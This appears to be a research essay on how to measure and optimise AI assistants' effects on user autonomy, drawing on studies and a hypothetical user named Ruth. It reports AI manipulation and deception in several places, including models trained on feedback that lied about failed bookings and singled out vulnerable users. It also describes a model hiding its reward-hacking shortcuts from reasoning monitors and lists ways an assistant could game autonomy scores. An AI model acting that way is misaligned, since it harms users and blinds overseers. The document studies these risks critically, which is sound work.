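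AI may not have been the only cause of the hollowness. Some students thought the project itself was pointless, and the deadlines were tight. An evaluator can still use a questionnaire to detect that people feel alienated from their work, even if it doesn't identify the cause.

### Which losses a score can register

Felt autonomy is therefore likely to register some kinds of erosion much better than others.

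| Kind of erosion | What happens to Ruth | Likely effect on her score |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure | The assistant's reminders make her feel guilty for skipping a day | Falls |
| Alienation | She sends emails that don't feel like hers and stops caring what they say | Falls, especially if the questions are about work |
| Unwanted dependence | She consults the assistant more than she would like and can't cut down | Falls |
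| Unnoticed steering | The assistant changes the subject whenever she mentions nursing | Stays the same or rises |
| Unnoticed loss of skill | She could no longer compare two loans alone, but hasn't tried | Stays the same or rises |

A person can start to notice a loss of autonomy when something reveals it, which moves the loss from the bottom of the table to the top. If the assistant is offline on the day Ruth has to choose a loan, she will discover that she can't choose one without it. Even then, she may mainly feel less *competent*, so an evaluator who looked only at the autonomy subscales could still miss the loss. People can also stop noticing a loss they once felt. Ruth may resent the reminders in March and no longer notice them by December, or response shift may have lowered her standard for what counts as feeling free.

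A fall in the autonomy score is therefore more informative than a steady or rising one. If users randomly assigned to one assistant feel less autonomous than those assigned to another, the developer has good reason to look for pressure, alienation or unwanted dependence. If both groups feel equally autonomous, the developer has some evidence against those problems but almost none about whether the assistant steers users or weakens their skills.

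How serious this gap is depends partly on how well unnoticed steering works. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, eight weeks of covert argument barely changed people's political views, which is somewhat reassuring. But an assistant can choose Ruth's savings plan without changing her convictions, just by recommending one when she has no strong preference, and she would have no reason to feel less free afterwards.

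## What can be measured without asking the user?

If an assistant steers Ruth without her noticing, her questionnaire answers won't show it, but other evidence might. Evaluators could read her conversations, test how the assistant treats people like her, or observe what she does without it. (Intentional binding also avoids self-report, but it can't show whether someone made a decision or left it to a computer.) Evaluators need to show construct validity for these methods, as they do for a questionnaire. A conversation log, for example, records what Ruth typed, which may be poor evidence of how autonomous she was.

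### Reading the conversations

*Who's in Charge?* covers 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers work for Anthropic. They call people *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't true to their own values, or their actions don't fit those values. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant could convince him that the forest is only scrubland, pressure him into putting the economy first, or write a public comment for him that misstates his view.

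This definition covers deception but leaves out most lost skills. The researchers count a lost skill as disempowering only if the person needed it to see the world accurately or to act on her values, so they don't count someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS.

Because a transcript rarely reveals a person's values, the researchers mainly rated the *potential* for disempowerment, which they divided into three kinds:

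- **Reality distortion:** the assistant could leave the user with false beliefs, for instance by confirming that her colleagues are plotting against her.
- **Value judgement distortion:** the user lets the assistant decide what is right or wrong, such as whether her partner is a bad person.
- **Action distortion:** the user hands over actions that depend on her values, for instance by having the assistant write her breakup message.

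An AI model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, leaving about 110,000. A more capable model then rated each kind of disempowerment potential as none, mild, moderate or severe. It also looked for signs that the harm had happened, which is called *actualised* disempowerment. For example, some users sent a message the assistant had drafted and then came back to say "it wasn't me".

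| What the model found | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential for reality distortion | 0.076% |
| Actualised reality distortion | 0.048% |
| Actualised action distortion | 0.018% |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
| The same, in conversations about health and wellness | About 5% |
| The same, in conversations about software development | Under 1% |

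The overall rates are low partly because about 40% of the conversations were about software. Ruth's questions about her partner belong to the category with the highest rate. The figures for actualised disempowerment are probably too low, because someone who regrets following the assistant's advice may never go back and tell it.

To check the ratings, one person labelled 50 conversations on seven qualities: the three kinds of potential and four risk factors, such as emotional attachment. The model chose the same level as the human in 74% of these 350 ratings and came within one level in 96%. The 96% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because on a four-level scale a model that always answered "mild" would be within one level of everything except "severe". With a single labeller, the check also can't measure how often people would disagree with each other.

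Fifty conversations are far too few to test the rates of rare events. Suppose the system wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe for reality distortion. In 100,000 conversations, that would produce about 50 false alarms, or two-thirds of the 76 severe ratings, and a check of 50 conversations would probably have missed these errors. The researchers warn against treating their rates as precise. The contrast between relationships and software is more trustworthy because it is large enough to hold despite considerable error.

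### Approval ratings

The researchers also analysed more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. For each of the three kinds of disempowerment, interactions with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs up than average. So did conversations in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs. Approval was well below average for actualised action distortion, but the researchers had identified those cases partly by users' expressions of regret.

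If the behaviour had bothered most users, these ratings should have been lower. A company that used approval as a rough substitute for an autonomy measure could therefore reward the conversations it ought to investigate. The ratings don't prove that people prefer to lose autonomy, because users chose which conversations to rate and nobody knows how they would have rated a reply that left more of the decision to them.

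### A year of separate conversations

The study rated each conversation separately, partly to protect privacy. Suppose a user named Ruth starts a new conversation every morning, asks what to do about one thing and does it. The rating scheme checks for repeated requests within a conversation, so it might rate all 300 of her conversations as mild or lower. Someone who read them in order might see that in March she had stopped making decisions by herself.

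The time between messages can also change what they mean. Mitchell and colleagues compare a user who mentions depressive thoughts ten times in one conversation with one who mentions them in ten weekly conversations. The first may just be exploring the subject, while the second may be at greater risk, even if both write the same amount.

Comparing samples from different months can't show whether individual users are becoming more dependent. In the interactions that users had rated, moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, even within the riskiest topics. Individual users may have become more dependent, different people may have started leaving ratings, or users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. A company would have to follow the same users over time to tell these explanations apart.

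Even a complete conversation history might not reveal what Ruth values. Suppose she asks an assistant to write a message telling her partner that she wants to separate, and she sends it unchanged. The assistant helped her carry out her own decision if she had spent months making up her mind and finds such messages hard to write, but it may have made the decision for her if she came to the conversation wanting only an apology. The transcripts could look much the same in both cases. *Who's in Charge?* accepts that deferring to an assistant isn't disempowering in itself, and recommends that future studies also interview users.

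### Guessing questionnaire scores from text

Some researchers want AI models to estimate questionnaire scores from what people write. A model would read Ruth's messages and estimate her autonomy score, instead of asking her to rate eight statements. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) profiles users on 26 psychological characteristics, including autonomy, which it bases on five statements adapted from an SDT questionnaire. An evaluator could repeat such estimates every day without taking up Ruth's time or prompting her to think about her autonomy.

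The estimates may be quite inaccurate. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) describes earlier work in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 estimated people's personality traits from their Facebook posts. The estimates correlated at 0.29 to 0.33 with the people's own questionnaire scores, so they accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in those scores. The models' stated confidence also did little to indicate how accurate they were. In a UK trial reported in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), a model rated how serious each participant's problem was from their conversation, and its ratings correlated at 0.35 with the participants' own. Newer models may do better, and autonomy may be easier or harder to infer than personality or the seriousness of a problem.

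A company with millions of users could make up for random error in the estimated scores by using more data. Suppose an assistant lowers felt autonomy by 0.1 standard deviations, the estimated scores correlate at 0.33 with felt autonomy, and the assistant affects those scores only through felt autonomy. The difference in estimated scores between groups would then be 0.033 standard deviations, so a trial would need about 14,400 people per group instead of 1,570.

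More data wouldn't correct a systematic error. If one assistant often asks Ruth what she wants, she will write more about her wishes, and her estimated autonomy may rise even if she then does whatever it recommends. If another just gives her instructions, she may reply "thanks" and leave the model little text to base its estimate on.

Mitchell and colleagues point out that people can be in a psychological state without expressing it. Ruth may feel trapped by her dependence on the assistant but never say so, because she only asks it about spreadsheets. If she resents this dependence and starts writing less, the model has less text from the period that matters most. An evaluator should therefore record such cases as "no evidence", not as "no loss of autonomy".

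It is also unclear how to validate these estimates. Comparing them with people's questionnaire answers is not enough, because a model that predicted Ruth's answers perfectly would also reproduce her failure to notice that the assistant was steering her. If the model's estimate differed from her answers, it might reflect something she missed or it might be wrong. Researchers would need other evidence, such as whether she can still make decisions by herself. Without such evidence, the estimates are weak grounds for raising an alarm, let alone for training a model.

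### Testing the assistant

Developers can also test an assistant before anyone uses it. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models on six behaviours that they consider supportive of human agency, using 500 simulated queries for each behaviour.

| Behaviour | What the simulated user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out crucial information | 24.2% |
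| Avoid value manipulation | Puts an unusual value, such as a love of palindromes, ahead of money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Includes a false claim in a paragraph of facts | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the assistant to make a major life decision | 39.2% |
| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Asks the assistant to be, say, a partner or financial adviser | 33.0% |

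GPT-4.1 wrote the queries and o3 judged the replies. Each reply started with 10 points and lost some for each fault. For instance, it lost 7 for giving the full solution to a student who had asked only for guidance.

The results varied so much between behaviours that an overall score would hide large differences. Anthropic's models scored highest on deferring important decisions (59.5%) and lowest on avoiding value manipulation (25.1%). Scores also changed between versions. Claude 3.5 models scored around 90% on maintaining social boundaries, but Claude 4 models scored 12% to 24%. The newest models in the test are from 2025, so the scores don't describe the assistants people use now.

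To check the AI judge, Sturgeon and colleagues had 468 people rate 900 of the replies. The judge agreed with the mean human score more closely (0.583) than individual people agreed with the mean score of the other raters (0.320), on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. But people disagreed so much about which replies support agency that their average is a weak standard for evaluating the judge.

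Even with better agreement, a high score wouldn't show that an assistant makes its users more autonomous. An assistant loses points on the test for deferring decisions if it makes a decision the user explicitly asked it to make. That makes sense if the user is distressed and will do whatever the assistant says. But if Ruth has thought hard about two similar job offers and wants someone to break the tie, she is delegating willingly, and a refusal could frustrate her autonomy. Similarly, an assistant that tells her how much her love of palindromes will cost her may be informing her rather than manipulating her.

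Each query is also a single message in English. Ruth's assistant put her off nursing by repeatedly bringing up her debts over many months, and each of its replies might have scored well. Sturgeon and colleagues warn that developers should not use the scores as optimisation targets, and they call for randomised trials of how these behaviours affect people.

*All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen* (2026) connects this kind of test to SDT. The researchers had models advise seven simulated help-seekers and used the METUX scale for the life sphere to score how well each model met their needs. DeepSeek-V3.2 supported autonomy most and frustrated it least, while Mistral-Medium did worst on both. Because a simulated help-seeker has no life outside the conversation, the scores can describe how a model gives advice but not whether it leaves a real person freer to do what matters to her.

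### Taking the assistant away

A more direct way to look for lost ability is to let people use an assistant and then remove it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments that did this. In the second, people solved three easy fraction problems alone. One group then worked through 11 more with GPT-5 available in a sidebar, while the other did the same problems without AI. The researchers then removed GPT-5 without warning, and everyone attempted three final problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, and there was no penalty for wrong answers.

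| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

All the differences were statistically significant except the one in skipping in the second experiment. The first experiment probably exaggerated the harm. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, but weak participants in the AI group could pass that test by copying the answers. In the second experiment, the researchers based this screening on problems people had solved alone, and the gap in solved problems shrank from 17 percentage points to 6.

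Solving fewer problems suggests lower capacity and skipping more suggests lower motivation, which are two parts of erosion. But the group without AI also got more practice, so part of the gap may reflect skill that AI users didn't gain rather than skill they lost. In the second experiment, people who said they had used AI mainly to get answers did solve a smaller share of the final problems than of the first three, while the group without AI stayed about level. However, people chose how to use the AI, so the comparison can't show that asking for answers caused the decline.

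People may also skip because they are annoyed at losing a tool that did the work, and they have little reason to continue if they are paid the same either way. The researchers tried to account for the interruption by giving the other group a sidebar of worked solutions and removing that too. But those people had already seen the solutions, so they had much less reason to be annoyed.

Participants used the AI for 10 to 15 minutes and the researchers tested them immediately afterwards, so the experiments don't show whether the effect lasts until the next day or what a year of use does. To measure the effect of a year's use, an evaluator could give Ruth and a comparison group the test with unfamiliar loan offers in January and again in December.

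A poor result in December would show that she had lost skill, but she might not care. Evaluators would have to choose tasks that users want to remain able to do. For many users, that probably rules out booking flights.

### Overriding advice

People who keep their own judgement should sometimes reject an assistant's advice, so evaluators might count how often they do. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, distinguishes how often people agree with AI advice from how often they change their first answer after seeing it. When the answer is a number, researchers can also calculate the *weight of advice*, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as how far people move towards the advice:

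weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

If Ruth plans to save £200 a month, the assistant recommends £300 and she settles on £280, the weight is 80 / 100, or 0.8. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely.

A high rate of overriding AI advice isn't necessarily a good sign. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Participants overrode the advice in 30.5% of all cases, made up of 20.8% where it was correct and 9.7% where it was incorrect. They were therefore right about 64% of the time, compared with 75% if they had always agreed with the AI.

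Participants showed some judgement, rejecting 39% of the incorrect advice and 28% of the correct advice. Reporting these two rates separately is much more informative than giving a single override rate. When Mishra and colleagues also showed participants the AI's separate assessments of the photos and the specifications, they accepted more of both the correct and the incorrect advice, so they had become more compliant without getting better at spotting mistakes.

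This method needs a correct answer. Experts could agree on whether a car was overpriced, but many questions, such as whether Ruth should become a nurse, have no correct answer that a panel could establish. Ruth may also reject accurate advice because she cares about something the assistant left out. That would count as an error here, even though her choice could be autonomous.

Another difficulty is that Ruth often asks the assistant before she has formed an opinion. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) counts people as accepting advice only if they first disagreed with it, which avoids treating every agreement as reliance. But if an evaluator made Ruth write down a first answer, she would have to do the thinking she usually skips.

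When the data don't include people's first answers, the same study compares people who received advice with people who didn't. Suppose 40% of people without an assistant choose a savings plan other than the one it would recommend, but only 10% of people with the assistant do. The advice has reduced that share by 30 of a possible 40 percentage points, so the acceptance rate is 75%. An evaluator could use this comparison to detect steering that nobody notices, such as recommending whichever plan pays the assistant's developer a commission. It would measure how strongly the assistant affects people's choices, but not whether they would object.

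### Acting on advice and regretting it

Evaluators can also check later what people did with the advice. In Luettgau and colleagues' trial, 2,302 people in the UK talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a comparison group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed personal matters said they had followed GPT-4o's advice, as did 62% even of those who had described their problem as very serious. They had no lasting gain in well-being compared with the group that discussed hobbies.

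In the hobby group, 59.5% also said they had followed the chatbot's advice, although it hadn't been instructed to give any. Some people may have been reporting things they would have done anyway. The follow-up relied on self-report, but people can probably report whether they booked a doctor's appointment more reliably than whether an assistant has made them freer. Evaluators could also check some of these actions against records. But following advice isn't evidence of lost autonomy, since Ruth may agree with it completely.

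Regret is more closely related to autonomy. A follow-up could ask Ruth whether she would make the same decision again, knowing how it turned out. *Who's in Charge?* reports that some users who had sent AI-written messages to partners or relatives wrote that they should have listened to their intuition. They complained not only that the messages had gone badly, but that the messages hadn't been their own.

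But people also regret free choices that turn out badly through bad luck. Randomly assigning users to two assistants would help, because bad luck should affect both groups about equally, so a difference in regret would be evidence that the assistants caused it. The opposite problem, that people may not regret choices that weren't free, is harder to fix. Most of the users who had taken up false beliefs with Claude's encouragement still held them and expressed no regret. Ruth doesn't regret giving up nursing either, because she no longer wants to be a nurse.

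An evaluator could count how often people reverse a decision soon after the assistant recommended it, for example by canceling a savings plan. This works only for decisions that people can undo.

### What each method sees and costs

| Method | What it can detect | What it misses | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy scales | Pressure, alienation and unwanted dependence that users notice | Unnoticed steering and lost skill | Users' time, and thousands of participants to detect small effects |
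| Analysis of conversations | Users handing over judgement, and assistants confirming false beliefs | Users' values, and whether they delegate willingly | Users' privacy, and access to company data |
| Tests of the assistant | Controlling or overhelpful replies, before release | Effects on real people, and steering spread over months | Little per test, but developers must repeat it for every model |
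| Behaviour outside the chat | Lost skill, changed choices and regret | Whether people gave up a skill or followed advice willingly | Recruiting people, testing them repeatedly and following them up |

The easiest method for outsiders is to test the assistant, because anyone who can query a model can run HumanAgencyBench on it. Users' conversations are much harder to get. Mitchell and colleagues note that some projects now let users donate their chat histories. However, people willing to donate conversations about private matters, such as their marriage, may not be typical users.

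## What happens if an AI system is optimised for autonomy scores?

Developers can use all these measures to learn how an assistant affects people, but some researchers also want to train models on them. Mitchell and colleagues propose turning long-term measures of users into limits on a model's behaviour or into a numerical reward. For instance, a company could adjust a model's training in response to signs in people's messages that they are losing skills, or automatically change an assistant's instructions when such signs cross a threshold. Autonomy scores are an obvious measure to use in either way.

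### The case for training on long-term outcomes

Developers already train assistants on people's reactions. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare replies and pick the one they prefer, and training makes similar replies more likely. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this works when people can judge a reply straight away, as with code, but works badly when they ask for help with their lives. Their example is someone who keeps asking about a romantic interest's ambiguous signals. The reply "They're probably just busy" is comforting and not wrong, so raters would tend to prefer it. After weeks of such replies, the user may have put off looking honestly at the situation, and comparing individual replies doesn't measure that harm.

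Anderson and colleagues point out that OpenAI has had to withdraw updates that made its models too flattering, which suggests that the problem isn't rare. *Who's in Charge?* also supports their point, since it found that users gave potentially disempowering conversations a thumbs-up more often than average.

Anderson and colleagues want companies to offer at least one mode that developers train and test for long-term well-being. Users would opt in and choose whether the assistant acts as a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them or a coach that challenges them. They could always overrule the assistant. Developers would send follow-up questions days or weeks later. At first they would use the answers only to evaluate the mode, and they would train on them after validating them. The questionnaires that Anderson and colleagues name measure life satisfaction and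 flourishing, not autonomy, but they want training to treat users' agency as a separate goal.

One objection is that follow-up answers are noisy and that collecting them intrudes on people's privacy. Anderson and colleagues accept both points, but reply that developers would otherwise go on optimising for engagement and retention, which also affect people's lives and which nobody audits. This is a good reply, because an autonomy score only has to be a better target than approval to be worth using.

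Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, also want training to take account of long-term effects, but they warn of what happened with recommender systems, the programs that choose what people see on video and social media sites. Early ones maximised clicks, views or likes. When platforms realised that clicks were a poor guide to people's interests, they mostly switched to retention and sustained engagement, which often failed to reduce harms such as addiction and sometimes made them worse. A measure isn't necessarily better because it is taken later, since an assistant's retention figures would rise if Ruth could no longer manage without it.

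Denton and colleagues list a boost to *perceived* autonomy as one of AI's short-term benefits and the erosion of personal agency as one of its long-term risks. If they are right, a developer who rewarded an AI system for making users feel autonomous could strengthen that feeling without noticing that users were losing agency over time.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law comes from an observation Charles Goodhart made in 1975 while writing about monetary policy. *Embedded Agency* (2019) credits Manheim and Garrabrant with separating at least four mechanisms that can produce the effect the law describes.

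*Regressional* Goodhart happens because the measure and the goal are imperfectly correlated. A basketball team that recruits on height alone gets very tall players, but not the best ones. Similarly, if a developer releases the version of an assistant with the highest autonomy score, that version's lead over the others is partly due to measurement error.

In *extremal* Goodhart, the measure tracks the goal over the usual range but not when optimisation pushes scores beyond it. Among ordinary users, someone who scores 4 out of 5 for autonomy is probably freer than someone who scores 3. But someone could score almost 5 because she has handed so many decisions to the AI system that she has nothing left to feel pressured about. According to *Embedded Agency*, extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart because the system's behaviour changes sharply.

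*Causal* Goodhart happens when the measure and the goal are correlated but changing the first doesn't change the second. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be longer and better, so a model that predicts quality may give longer answers higher scores. A developer who selects the highest-scoring answers then gets longer answers that are no better. Similarly, users who feel free may change more of an assistant's settings, but repeatedly prompting everyone to change them wouldn't make users freer.

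*Adversarial* Goodhart, one of the four forms summarised in *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020), occurs when someone games the measure. A product team might survey users only on days when the assistant had worked well. A model could also game the measure, for instance by talking users into reporting more autonomy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) described its models as too weak to carry out such strategies, but warned that later models might manage it.

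Psychologists know this problem from testing people. *Machine Psychometrics* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, 2026) lists coaching, leaked questions and the wish to make a good impression among the things that can spoil a test. In those cases, the person taking the test usually has a reason to want a better score. Ruth has no such reason and would answer honestly, but the developer wants a higher score, and its product talks to her every day before she fills in the questionnaire.

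### Choosing the best of 100 versions

Suppose a developer makes 100 versions of an assistant, tries each on a different group of users and releases the one with the highest average autonomy score. Across the versions, the scores correlate at 0.5 with the true effect on users' autonomy, and both are normally distributed. The highest of 100 values from a normal distribution is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The winner's true effect is then, on average:

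expected true effect = correlation × expected score = 0.5 × 2.5 = 1.25 standard deviations above the mean

Selecting on the score has helped, because the winner is usually better than a version picked at random. But a developer that treats the score as the true effect will think the improvement is twice as large as it is. There is also about an 8% chance that the winner is worse for autonomy than the average version. Testing more versions widens the gap between the winner's score and its true effect. With 10,000 versions, the winner's score would be about 3.9 standard deviations above average, and its true effect about 1.9.

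*Embedded Agency* considers this form of the problem the easiest to fix, because a developer can use Bayesian statistics to discount high scores. A developer that knew the correlation was 0.5 would halve the 2.5. But to find the correlation, the developer would have to measure the true effect of at least some versions in another way.

The calculation also assumes that very large errors are rare. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the effect of heavy optimisation depends on how often the measure is extremely far from the goal. The paper distinguishes a weak Goodhart's law, where optimising the measure too far does nothing for the goal, from a strong one, where it harms the goal. Optimisation is more likely to harm the goal when extreme errors are frequent.

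For example, suppose that one of the 100 versions happens to ask users which decision they are proudest of just before the survey, and that this adds 4 standard deviations to its score without affecting their autonomy. That version would score highest about nine times out of ten, and its true effect would on average be barely better than that of a version picked at random. The standard deviation here measures the spread between versions, so if the versions are very similar, an error of 4 standard deviations might be only a few tenths of a point on the questionnaire.

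Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that developers can't know in advance when further optimisation will become harmful. They conclude that developers need to limit how far they optimise general-purpose AI, a much broader claim than one about questionnaires. For autonomy scores, their argument suggests that success with a little optimisation is weak evidence that more would be safe. A developer that has used a score to choose sensibly among three versions of a system can't assume that the same score will work well for choosing among 3,000.

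### A higher score with less autonomy

The score can also reward a change that makes people less autonomous. To see how, divide an average score into two parts:

reported autonomy = true autonomy + reporting shift

The reporting shift is whatever moves people's answers without moving their autonomy. Suppose the developer is considering two changes to the assistant, with these effects on a five-point scale:

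| Change | True autonomy | Reporting shift | Reported autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant asks Ruth what she thinks before it gives advice | +0.1 | 0 | +0.1 |
| The assistant gives advice at once and praises her for deciding well | −0.1 | +0.3 | +0.2 |

A developer who relies on the score will choose the praise. After five updates with the same effects, reported autonomy would be one point higher and true autonomy half a point lower.

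A better trial wouldn't prevent this mistake. Under the earlier trial assumptions, a trial completed by about 525 people per group would have an 80% chance of detecting the second change's 0.1-point lead. A larger trial would make the developer more confident in the wrong choice. Random assignment doesn't help either, because the assistant itself causes the shift. The error also isn't independent of the goal, since the same reply raises one and lowers the other. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) sets out to formalise the law without assuming such independence.

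This matters more if the reporting shift is easier to change than autonomy, which it probably is. Ruth's autonomy depends on her manager, her debts and her partner, and an assistant can improve her situation only slowly. But her answers to four short statements may depend partly on what the assistant told her that morning.

### Six ways to raise the score

An assistant or its developer could raise autonomy scores in at least six ways without making anyone more autonomous. These follow from how the questionnaires work, but measuring the size of each effect would require experiments.

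The simplest way to raise autonomy scores is to offer trivial choices. The assistant could ask Ruth which greeting she prefers and whether she wants her budget in blue or green, while still choosing her savings plan for her. She might then agree more strongly that she has choice and freedom in what she does. A few options could be enough, since people with two options in Faas and colleagues' drone experiment felt about as autonomous as people with six.

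The assistant could also tell Ruth that the decision was hers. When she accepts its plan, it might congratulate her on choosing what suits her values, and she may remember this when she rates whether her decisions reflect what she really wants. A developer couldn't simply ban such messages, because reminding Ruth that she is free to refuse can actually support her autonomy.

Flattery could work through her mood, since people who are more satisfied with life also tend to score higher for autonomy.

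An assistant could also raise Ruth's score by lowering her expectations, though this would be slower. Her standard for what counts as freedom can drift over a year even if nobody wants it to. Once the score is a target, training would favour an assistant that caused the drift. Maier and colleagues describe a general version of this problem, in which a system changes the people who supply its data, as a recommender system changes its users' habits.

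Changing when the survey appears could raise Ruth's score without affecting her. If her daily ratings vary around her usual level with a standard deviation of 0.6, surveying her only on better-than-average days would raise her average by about 0.48 points. A company could do this by accident if its survey appeared whenever someone finished a task.

Finally, a company's average rises when dissatisfied users quit, as it did in the earlier example of 100 employees trying an assistant.

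Ordinary product testing could produce all six. Companies routinely give different versions of a product to different users and keep the version with the best average result. A version with more buttons or a more flattering tone may win even if nobody on the team meant to game the score. Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to treat different users differently, because it adjusts the model according to the reward for individual conversations.

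| Route | What product testing could select | What reinforcement learning could add |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial choices | A version that asks everyone about colours and greetings | Offering them to the users who respond to them |
| Saying the decision was the user's | A standard message after each decision | Wording that appeals to each user |
| Flattery | A warmer tone for everyone | Praising one user for caution and another for daring |
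| Lower expectations | A version that happens to lower them, if trials last for months | Lowering them at the pace each user will accept, if the reward covers months |
| Survey timing | Whichever moment gives the highest average | Cheering users up when a survey is due |
| Losing dissatisfied users | A version that unhappy people quit sooner | Discouraging users who are likely to score low |

### What training on user feedback has produced

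*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model will learn to treat users differently in order to please them. The researchers trained models on thumbs up and thumbs down from users simulated by AI models. They started mainly from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training. In each round, they collected ratings of the latest model's replies and trained it to produce more replies like the popular ones and fewer like the unpopular ones.

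Within a few rounds, the model had learned to manipulate and deceive. In therapy-style conversations, it encouraged users who wanted to steal, take drugs or become violent. When a ticket booking failed, it claimed to have succeeded, because users couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about it. When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, it left out the dangers.

At first, all the simulated users rewarded bad behaviour. The researchers then repeated the therapy experiment with two kinds of simulated user. They described some as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and only these rewarded harmful encouragement. They described the others as independent and able to make their own decisions. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to recognise these less independent users and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else suitable advice.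 It could do this even when the descriptions didn't call the vulnerable users gullible.

An average autonomy score would be a poor way to detect a tactic that harms only a small share of users. If an assistant lowered autonomy by one point for 2% of its users and didn't affect the rest, the average would fall by 0.02 points. Detecting that drop would take about 13,100 participants completing the study in each group, even if the harmed users noticed their loss and reported it. The assistant can still learn the tactic through reinforcement learning, because it receives a separate reward for each conversation with a vulnerable user.

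Williams and colleagues also tried to prevent the harm. Adding ordinary safety data did little, even when it made up as much as three-quarters of the training data, although the models then did better on safety tests. Using another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The booking assistant stopped lying about failed bookings and began to talk users out of travelling, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Ruth would have trouble noticing such steering. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no difference between the manipulative models and the original.

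These experiments don't show how often real users would reward such behaviour, because the researchers designed the simulated users to reward it. The researchers call one set-up unrealistic, but argue that a small minority of susceptible users would be enough to produce the behaviour. The conversations were also very short. Training on exchanges of up to ten steps was unstable and didn't clearly increase the harm, so the study can't show what training on a year of conversations would do.

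Some evidence comes from real people. Wen and colleagues (cited by Williams and colleagues) found that training on human feedback can lead a model to mislead the people who rate its answers to factual and coding questions. OpenAI's flattering updates later showed that a similar problem can reach a released product. In a 2026 study, Myra Cheng and colleagues (cited by Anderson and colleagues) found that flattering models made people more dependent on them and less inclined to behave considerately towards others. The evidence that approval-based training encourages flattery is therefore fairly strong, but the evidence that a model will learn to single out vulnerable users still comes from simulations.

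### Fewer complaints

If a developer penalised an assistant whenever users reported pressure, training might reduce the complaints without reducing the pressure. Something similar has happened with a model's written reasoning. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it to check for shortcuts, such as exploiting a flaw in a test instead of solving the problem. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not used for any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts also applied to the written reasoning.

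Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The model's use of words related to shortcuts fell by 61%, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run where training no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. The penalty therefore probably taught the model not to mention the shortcuts it took.

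This is only an analogy, because Google's training acted directly on the model that wrote the reasoning, whereas an assistant can change Ruth's answers only by influencing her, which is harder. But a developer who saw complaints fall by 61% after such a penalty would also need other evidence that the pressure had fallen.

### A reward that arrives months late

Training on autonomy scores would be difficult even if nothing distorted them. Developers currently use ratings that arrive within seconds, while the effect on Ruth's autonomy may take a year to appear. By December, the developer may have replaced the model she talked to in January, so her score would arrive too late to train it. Denton and colleagues note that evidence about long-term effects usually comes after developers have finished a model and seldom influences how they train the next one.

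The developer would also have to work out which conversations caused the change. Reinforcement learning researchers call this problem *credit assignment*. Ruth's whole year produces one change in her score, and her new manager may be responsible for most of it. If six conversations put her off nursing, each would get the same reward as any of the hundreds about recipes and spreadsheets.

A calculation shows how thinly this spreads the signal. Suppose Ruth and other users each have 1,000 conversations a year, and in each conversation there is a 50% chance that the assistant gives its recommendation before asking what the user thinks. Each time it does, the user loses 0.001 points of autonomy, or about half a point over the year. By chance, most users will have had between 470 and 530 such conversations, so the habit makes their scores differ by no more than about 0.06 points. The developer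 would need more than 20,000 users to detect the harm through such small differences.

A developer could learn the same thing far more easily by assigning each user to a group that either always or never gets the recommendation first. The two groups' scores would differ by a full point, which a dozen or so people per group would be enough to detect. But a developer can test only a few habits this way, whereas reinforcement learning adjusts many features of a model's replies at once.

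### Rewarding a prediction

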